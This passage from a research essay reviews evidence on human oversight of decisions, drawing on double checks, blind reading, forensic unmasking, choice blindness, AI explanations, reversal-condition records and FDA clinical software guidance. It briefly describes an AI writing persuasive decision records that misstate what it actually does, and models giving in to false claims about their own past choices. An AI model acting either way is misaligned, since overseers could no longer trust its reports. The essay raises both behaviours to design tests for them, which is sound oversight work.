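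These rules reflect professional judgement about what counts as proof, but they do not show how often reperformance catches errors. Medicine has better data on that.

### Independent double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, defines independence strictly, so neither nurse may know the other's result. Holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to confirm that it contains 5 units of insulin does not qualify, because the question gives the colleague the first nurse's result.

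ISMP states that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Detection rates vary widely across the studies it lists. Two found rates of 95%, one of them by planting artificial errors. In a simulation, nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% if the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. In another, adding a second person raised detection of the wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of wrong doses only from 9% to 33%. A second check can evidently work very well, but how well depends on the type of error and on how specific the instructions are.

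Results on real wards are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found only three of good quality. One showed a significant association between double checking and fewer errors, one showed none, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The researchers who ran that study questioned whether the difference was clinically important.

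Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, help to explain the gap. They observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, with 298 nurses taking part. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses checked independently for only 36 of them (1%). For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Mandatory double-checking was not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

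This is good evidence that primed checks add little, but we can learn almost nothing from it about independent ones. When nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention to checks they thought worthwhile, or chosen to check when they had more time, so it is hard to attribute the reduction to the check itself.

Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, which may be one reason so few were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available as barriers. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. ISMP recommends reserving independent checks for a few high-risk tasks, and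 repeated this advice in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, its reply to Koyama and colleagues.

Even a fully independent check can miss errors that have an outside cause, as ISMP describes. A second person will rarely repeat the first person's own slip, such as an arithmetic error. But if a label is confusing or a package is badly designed, the second nurse sees the same thing and may make the same mistake without knowing what the first nurse concluded.

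### Blind second readings of mammograms

In many European breast screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to study whether it matters if the second reader can see the first reader's decision. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see it.

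When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if that decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, visibility made almost no difference. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group for arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a recall prevents that review. Where the second reader worked blind, 22.1% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% elsewhere. There was no clear difference in how many cancers the programme found.

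Cooper and colleagues caution that blinding may not have caused the improvement. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader worked blind, although first readers never had an earlier decision to copy. Centres that use blinding may have more experienced staff or different patients. The effect on the second reader's agreement is also fairly small, so second readers who could see the first decision were clearly not just copying it.

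Dutch results show how much the effect of blind reading depends on the rule for disagreements. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier study of a programme that recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. Blind reading raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83%, but also raised the number of false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings under the same rule. The first readers found 616 cancers. Blind second readers found 82 more, but also recalled another 530 women who did not have cancer. Some of the extra cancers were small and slow-growing, and might never have caused harm.

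A programme that aims to miss as few cancers as possible may accept 530 false alarms in exchange for 82 more diagnoses. An agency that adds an independent reviewer to an AI faces the same kind of choice, and needs to decide beforehand what to do when the two disagree.

### Sequential unmasking in forensics

In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. Examiners who have seen a suspect's print can start to see its features in an unclear crime-scene print and then treat them as evidence of a match.

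Linear sequential unmasking is designed to prevent this. As *Biased and Biasing* explains, the examiner must begin with the actual evidence, before seeing the suspect's material or hearing a theory of the crime. Other information follows in a planned order, starting with the more objective and less biasing items. For example, a detective would watch the video recording before reading an eyewitness's statement. Unlike a double check, this procedure can protect the judgement of a single person, and it still lets the examiner eventually use all the relevant information. The judgement-first procedure for AI works on the same principle.

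The need for such protection is well established. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. There is less evidence on the remedies, and much of it concerns blind verification, a related practice in which a second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* reports that in real firearms cases, pairs of examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence for 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner worked blind, but only 12.5% when the review was not blind. Status also seemed to affect how disagreements were resolved, because the odds that a proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners. These figures show that open review had been hiding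 a great deal of disagreement. They cannot show that blind examiners were more accurate, because nobody knows the correct answer for certain in real cases.

Scientific American reports that firearms examiners in a Rhode Island case matched two cartridge cases that the same gun could not have fired. They had concentrated on a few marks that lined up and overlooked obvious differences in shape. The colleagues who verified the match already knew the examiners' conclusion, which made the problem worse. An outside expert eventually discovered the error.

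Where researchers do know the right answer, a second examiner appears to help. In a Miami-Dade Police Department study funded by the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), fingerprint examiners working without verification missed 7.5% of true matches, according to Crime Scene Investigator Network's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* NIJ's *Evaluative Research* reports that with independent verification, they missed 3% and made no false identifications. Examiners were already very accurate on their own, so verification had few errors to catch.

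### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Auditors, nurses, radiologists and forensic examiners try to keep a second judgement separate from the first. Separation prevents copying, but two people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested how often this happens in software.

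Engineers had proposed "N-version programming" to make critical systems more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions will both fail on only one input in a million. Aircraft and railway systems already used pairs of programs when Knight and Leveson published their results in 1986.

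Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

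The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs if their failures were independent. This happened on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level was 2.33.

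Programs from the two universities often failed together, so a shared classroom does not explain the result. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of certain parts of the problem rather than the specification. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others shared.

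The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the participants had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* later argued that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail.

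The question has become practical again because AI has made programs easy to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. If the same model writes them all, there is even less reason to expect the versions to fail independently than there was when 27 students wrote them.

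The factor of ten cannot apply to the loan example, because the AI there is wrong in only 5% of cases. The AI and the loan officer can therefore both be wrong in at most 5% of cases, which is less than seven times the 0.75% that independence predicts. But the cause of the overlap may well apply. An application with misleading payslips or an unusual employment history is likely to be hard for both the AI and the officer. A bank can hide the AI's recommendation from the officer, but it can learn how many errors they share only by comparing their separate decisions on cases where it knows the right answer.

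## Giving reasons afterwards: justification and rationalisation

An examiner who cannot find out how an overseer reached a decision can still ask for the reasons. Asking takes little effort, works for old cases, and lets the examiner credit overseers who understand an answer they could not have found alone. But it is the weaker half of the criterion, because people are good at finding reasons for a decision once they have accepted it.

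Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons prevents few errors unless they find wrong recommendations much harder to defend than right ones. If a reviewer can write a convincing paragraph for 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones, the requirement lowers a 5% error rate only to about 4.7%. To measure the difference, an examiner has to see what the reviewer would write in support of the opposite decision. Psychologists have run similar experiments since 2005.

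### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected immediately in 46 of 354 such rounds (13%). Even counting suspicions they mentioned later, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

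In the other rounds, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile when the photograph showed a solemn face. Raters who did not know which rounds involved the trick found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

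People can be fooled about opinions they can argue for, as well as about which face they prefer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed mass surveillance of email now appeared to support it. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of participants let at least one stand, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but even when they had chosen a rating at either end of the scale, about a third of reversals went uncorrected.

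Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on a task closer to AI oversight. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers, as people do to produce ratings for training chatbots. In four of the 20 rounds, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed in 9% of these rounds, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

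Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, object that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and each saw eight swaps. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but picked out 84% when they looked through all the pairs afterwards. The ten people who had reported none later identified an average of 6.7 out of eight. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even when they said nothing.

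This is a strong objection to the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it does less to restore confidence in their reasons. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, so they could defend a choice even when they had noticed that it wasn't theirs. An official who doubts a recommendation but assumes the system must have some basis for it could easily do the same.

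### When the AI supplies the reasons

An overseer using a language model may not need to think of reasons, because the model writes them. Designers once hoped that such explanations would help people spot wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021. According to Lumbroso's (2026) summary in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not help the human and AI together outperform whichever was better alone. A follow-up study in 2023 found the same problem when people were shown the features that had influenced the model, but examples they could reason from did improve their decisions.

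*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with text from a modern chatbot. Each of 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

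| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants agreed more often with Theta's wrong answers than its right ones when they saw only the answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both, but more so with right answers. The explanations therefore helped somewhat, though participants still accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. They accepted right answers more often only when they saw sources, and approval must meet at least that standard to guard against error.

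The improvement was modest. Participants who saw sources without an explanation still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users cannot count on.

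Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Three examples are too few to rule out the influence of the questions themselves, but the results for sources and contradictions both fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps people verify the answer.

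More recent evidence points in the same direction but is less certain than it first appeared. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. A revised version of their paper reports that the differences across the four types of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055) and concludes that no single type works for every task.

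Explanations can also change which mistakes people make. Trade publications, such as iStart in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported that AI explanations had led evaluators to turn down promising innovations. The reports were based on *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and a written rationale.

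According to Okoone, a consultancy that summarised the study, recommendations without a rationale brought evaluators closer to the verdicts of a panel of four experts, but adding a rationale removed this gain. Evaluators were more likely to follow a recommendation to reject when it came with a rationale. They accepted fewer proposals that the panel considered weak, but rejected substantially more that it considered good. In signal detection terms, the rationale seems to have made evaluators stricter but no better at telling good proposals from weak ones.

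The rate of agreement would not have revealed this. Evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without the rationale, and 54% of the time when they did not. The panel's verdicts are also only opinions about early-stage ideas, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

### Parallel construction

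Reasons for a decision can be true, and even sufficient, but have little to do with how it was made. In policing, "parallel construction" means rebuilding a case from other evidence to hide where it began. Reuters reported in 2013 that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to do this. Suppose a secret wiretap reveals that a van is carrying drugs. Officers follow the van until it changes lanes without signalling, then pull it over and find the drugs with a sniffer dog. Their report begins with the lane change and leaves out the wiretap.

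This is a hard case for the criterion because the arrest meets it. Anyone who reads the report can justify the arrest from the evidence, which doesn't support letting the driver go. But the defence never learns of the wiretap, so it cannot ask whether the wiretap was legal or how reliable such tips are. If officers stop 50 vans on similar tips and find drugs in five, the courts see five strong cases and don't see the other 45 stops.

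The decision to stop the van is harder to justify. Changing lanes without signalling is a reason to stop this van, but also a reason to stop every other driver who did the same that morning. An examiner who applies the criterion to each step, not just to the arrest, can therefore see that a reason for choosing this van is missing, but only with information about the drivers the officers ignored, which is not in the report.

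Something similar can happen when an AI system flags a benefit claimant as a likely fraud. An investigator might comb through the file, find an undeclared payment and write a decision that mentions only the payment. The payment may well justify the penalty, but the investigator did not look as hard at claimants the system did not flag, and this claimant cannot challenge a flag that the decision leaves out. Even a sound justification should therefore come with a record of what the AI contributed.

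### Defending a swapped decision

Choice-blindness experiments suggest a way to test an overseer's reasons. An examiner takes files that a loan officer has decided, reverses the decision in some of them, and asks the officer to justify the decision in every file. If the examiner has changed an approval to a refusal and the officer objects that the payslips don't support it, the officer has shown some understanding of the case. If the officer defends the refusal instead, raters who don't know which decisions the examiner reversed can compare those reasons with the ones the officer gave for the unaltered decisions. If both sets are equally convincing, the officer's reasons are poor evidence that a decision is right.

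Participants in the study by Grassi and colleagues often kept quiet about the swaps because they took them for a mistake or part of the procedure. The examiner should therefore warn officers that some files contain altered decisions and give them an easy way to object. Warned officers will probably look harder than usual, so the test measures what they can do rather than what they do in their daily work.

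An officer might also recognise a swap by remembering the original decision. Using a colleague's files avoids this. The examiner should also leave out files in which the evidence is balanced. A trained lawyer can argue for almost anything on request, so the examiner should ask whether the officer accepts the decision, rather than only asking for the best case in its favour.

The procedure may lead officers who defend a bad refusal to believe in it. Wu cites earlier studies in which people's swapped choices influenced their later preferences. The examiner should tell the officers about the swaps afterwards and keep altered files away from live cases.

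Such a test would still be needed if a language model replaced the officer. Wu told 15 models, most released in 2024 or 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Many that resisted gave in when Wu stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median rate of giving in was 91%.

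### Saying what would have reversed the decision

Lumbroso proposes that every important choice in delegated work should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. The proposal mainly concerns AI agents that make decisions on a person's behalf, for instance while writing software, but it applies equally to a loan officer. An examiner can test "Refused because monthly repayments would exceed 40% of income; approved if they fell below 30%", but not "Refused after careful consideration of all the circumstances". Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been the same whatever the content, so giving a reversal condition amounts to claiming that different content would have changed the decision.

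A full record in Lumbroso's format lists the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the level of confidence and the "falsifier" (the condition for reversal). The record is best written at the time of the decision. Lumbroso cites research on accountability that distinguishes reasons people must give beforehand, to an audience whose views they don't know, from reasons they must give afterwards. Having to give reasons afterwards encourages people to say whatever the audience wants to hear. Some courts already require judges to state their reasons in their judgments.

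Lumbroso's worked example concerns how a mobile app should keep its users logged in. The record recommends short-lived digital passes that the app renews automatically, because they suit mobile apps. The main alternative is a session that a central server checks at every request. According to the record, this alternative would be the better choice if security reviewers required the ability to lock a user out at the next request, or if a website replaced the mobile app.

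The reconstruction test has two parts. The first covers steps 1 and 2 below, and the second covers steps 3 and 4.

1. After the AI has written the record, the examiner thinks of changes to the task. Some should reverse the choice, such as a demand for immediate lockout. Others should make no difference, such as a new colour scheme.
2. A second reader, who may be a person or a model but took no part in the work, sees only the record. For each change, the reader predicts whether the choice will hold or flip, and points to what in the record supports the prediction.
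3. The examiner gives the original task to the same version of the same AI, without the record, and then gives it the task again with each change.
4. The examiner compares each prediction with whether the AI switched to another option.

| | AI switches | AI does not switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader predicted a switch** | The prediction was right | The stated condition may be decorative, or the AI may have been right to ignore it |
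| **Reader predicted no switch** | An unstated reason may have driven the choice, or the AI may be inconsistent | The prediction was right |

Some results don't fit in the table. If the project adds a website alongside the mobile app, for example, the record implies only that the choice is open again. Lumbroso would report such cases separately, along with records that support no prediction and runs in which the AI fails to repeat its original choice on the unchanged task. The score is the share of predictions that the AI's choices confirm. Lumbroso suggests comparing it with the approval rate, since an overseer might approve nearly every record even if few support correct predictions of what the AI does.

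The second part is there because an AI could learn to write clear, persuasive records that don't describe what it does. Such records would pass the first part easily, but predictions based on them should fail when the examiner runs the task again. But if eight of ten changes are irrelevant, a reader who always predicts "no switch" will probably score about 80% without understanding anything, so it makes sense to score the relevant and irrelevant changes separately.

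A high score also doesn't mean the decision was good. A lending model that refuses everyone from one postcode and states this as its rule could score perfectly. Lumbroso accepts that the test shows only whether a record predicts the AI's choices, not whether the record's premises are true.

Lumbroso has not yet run the test either, even on the worked example. The format has proved difficult to follow. When Lumbroso's team audited ten falsifiers from its own work, in all ten it had stated what would be lost by changing course instead of what would justify the change.

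Something close to the second part does work on a larger scale. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes investigations that test explanations of language models' behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring the effect. In one, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The researchers count an edit as effective if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less. They expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, even those that sound compelling, so they rely on the measured results.

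Human overseers are harder to test this way, because a loan officer cannot forget a case and decide it again. An examiner could slip altered copies of old files into the officer's later work, but the officer may recognise them. The first part of the test is easier. A colleague reads the officer's reasons and predicts what the officer would have decided if, say, the applicant had earned more. If the reasons support no prediction, either the officer had no grounds for the decision or the record doesn't contain them.

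## Clinical decision support: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law uses a version of this criterion to decide which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must oversee. The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some programs that give recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, a program must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the program when making decisions about a patient.

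In effect, the exemption lets a doctor's review replace the regulator's. If a program lets the doctor examine the basis for its recommendations and meets some other conditions, the FDA does not regulate it as a device. Otherwise the program remains a device, and the FDA can require clearance or approval before it goes on sale.

### What developers should disclose

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the law. To be exempt, a program must meet all four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline. It must offer recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to review the basis for those recommendations.

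To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it suits
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and why they matter
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the particular patient, and a warning if any input is missing or unexpected

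A developer must make these disclosures even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. In one of the guidance's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails criterion 4 because the doctor cannot see which parts of the record it used, which variables mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on separate data. Another program ranks treatments for depression using published studies. It fails because it neither supplies the full reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

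Software for urgent decisions fails criterion 4 no matter how much information it provides. The FDA reasons that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias grows when they have no time to consider other information. Ghanem rejects hurried case-by-case approval for the same reason.

The guidance is more lenient towards programs that recommend only one thing. A program normally breaks the rule against directing the professional's judgement (criterion 3) if it gives a single specific output rather than a list of options. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Its example is software that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

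When a program recommends only one antibiotic, the doctor must still be able to review the basis for it. Justifying that choice requires comparing it with alternatives, which the doctor now has to think of because the program doesn't list them, as it would if it offered three antibiotics. Deciding whether only one option is appropriate is also a medical judgement, and the developer makes it before the doctor sees anything.

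### Which form of the test this is

Criterion 4 follows the lenient reading, since the doctor sees the recommendation together with its grounds and doesn't have to show that they would have reached it alone. The criterion is closest to justification and checking, but some of the disclosures help with neither. For example, validation results help a doctor decide whether to use the software at all, but only information about the particular patient can help the doctor recognize that the software is wrong for that patient.

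The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to do, not what doctors do with it. The guidance comes closest to observing behaviour when it notes that developers may sometimes need to run usability tests. A developer could follow every recommendation without any evidence that a doctor had ever caught a mistake.

In one FDA example, a program reads the records of a patient with end-stage kidney disease and lists the treatments that practice guidelines suggest. It shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment and reports any missing data. The program passes criterion 4. It would also pass a test of reproduction, because a kidney specialist with the guideline and the patient's chart could produce the list unaided. The display is an incomplete certificate, because tracing a treatment back to the guideline lets the specialist confirm that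 it belongs on the list, but not that the program has left nothing off.

The FDA is willing not to regulate a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still regulate the program as a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The inputs and even the formula might be nearly the same, but a doctor who has to act on a warning today has less time to question it. Regulation lets the FDA assess how reliable the warnings are, but it doesn't give the doctor more time, so the doctor has to trust the FDA's assessment.

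Software that labels a picture of a skin lesion malignant or benign is a device because it analyses a medical image, whether or not it meets criterion 4. Yet a dermatologist can diagnose the same lesion by looking at it, so this may be the easiest of the three outputs for an overseer to reproduce. Whether a program counts as a device is therefore a poor guide to whether a doctor could oversee it.

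### Whether seeing the basis helps

Criterion 4 assumes that doctors who can see the grounds for a recommendation will rely on it less blindly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, as the top entry in a ranked list of five, or at the end of step-by-step reasoning.

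| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (top entry) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

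Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Diagnoses were clearly better overall with this format, but the last column does not support their account of why. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 had got right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison, however, leaves out the cases where the format mattered most.

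Radiologists in this study were most likely to follow a wrong answer when it headed a ranked list. This complicates the FDA's case for lists, which is that they leave the choice to the professional. The finding rests on seven cases at most, and some radiologists might have made the same mistake unaided, so it is a reason to test lists before relying on them, not to abandon them.

### Doctors who gave up right answers

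Radiologists can read a scan without help, but may not use that ability once they have seen a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives figures from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures do not show how the readers would have done without a suggestion.

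Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) also measured unaided accuracy in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

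Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half first classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their classification.

Across both groups, accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The judgement-first group's unaided accuracy at recognising murmurs did not change significantly, but their final answers got worse as the AI did. From the second block onwards, participants using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than participants were unaided, so they were correcting some of its errors and adopting others.

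The last block is the clearest case of participants having an ability and not using it. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so it contradicted judgement-first participants only when they were right. Any drop from their unaided accuracy therefore came from correct answers they gave and then changed. Their final accuracy in the block was 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

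This result is disappointing for the judgement-first procedure, which Green considered promising, but it doesn't show that the procedure does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. A simple comparison of the two averages in the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09, so that gap alone could be due to chance. The difference in pattern across all four blocks was significant, however (p = 0.037). The procedure also had a benefit that the scores don't measure, because only the participants' first answers could show that their skill was intact and that the AI's advice was the problem.

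Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants in the judgement-first group became less confident in their own first answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

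The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation and had described the recordings used to train it. The FDA recommends disclosing the same kinds of information. Accuracy figures describe how the software performed when the developer tested it, so they can give false reassurance if it later malfunctions.

Real malfunctions may be very different from this one. The AI failed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from another recording. They meant the mismatch as an extra warning, but because of it, it is impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from the AI's wrong answers. Participants also had no patient to examine. On a ward they would have had more evidence to check the AI against, but less time and more distractions.

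### Training and experience of outcomes

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

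Doctors who received only error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. If the whole difference arose in the three flawed cases, the doctors given flawed advice would still have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases, so they were far from copying the AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

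*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested in two online experiments whether doctors discover an AI's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. Doctors saw 60 fictitious patients, half labelled by an AI as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were unrelated to the patients' actual sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

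In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked equally well for everyone. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They rated it 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

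By following the labels, the doctors produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At those rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the first group got the drug. To find the error, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, while keeping count in their head.

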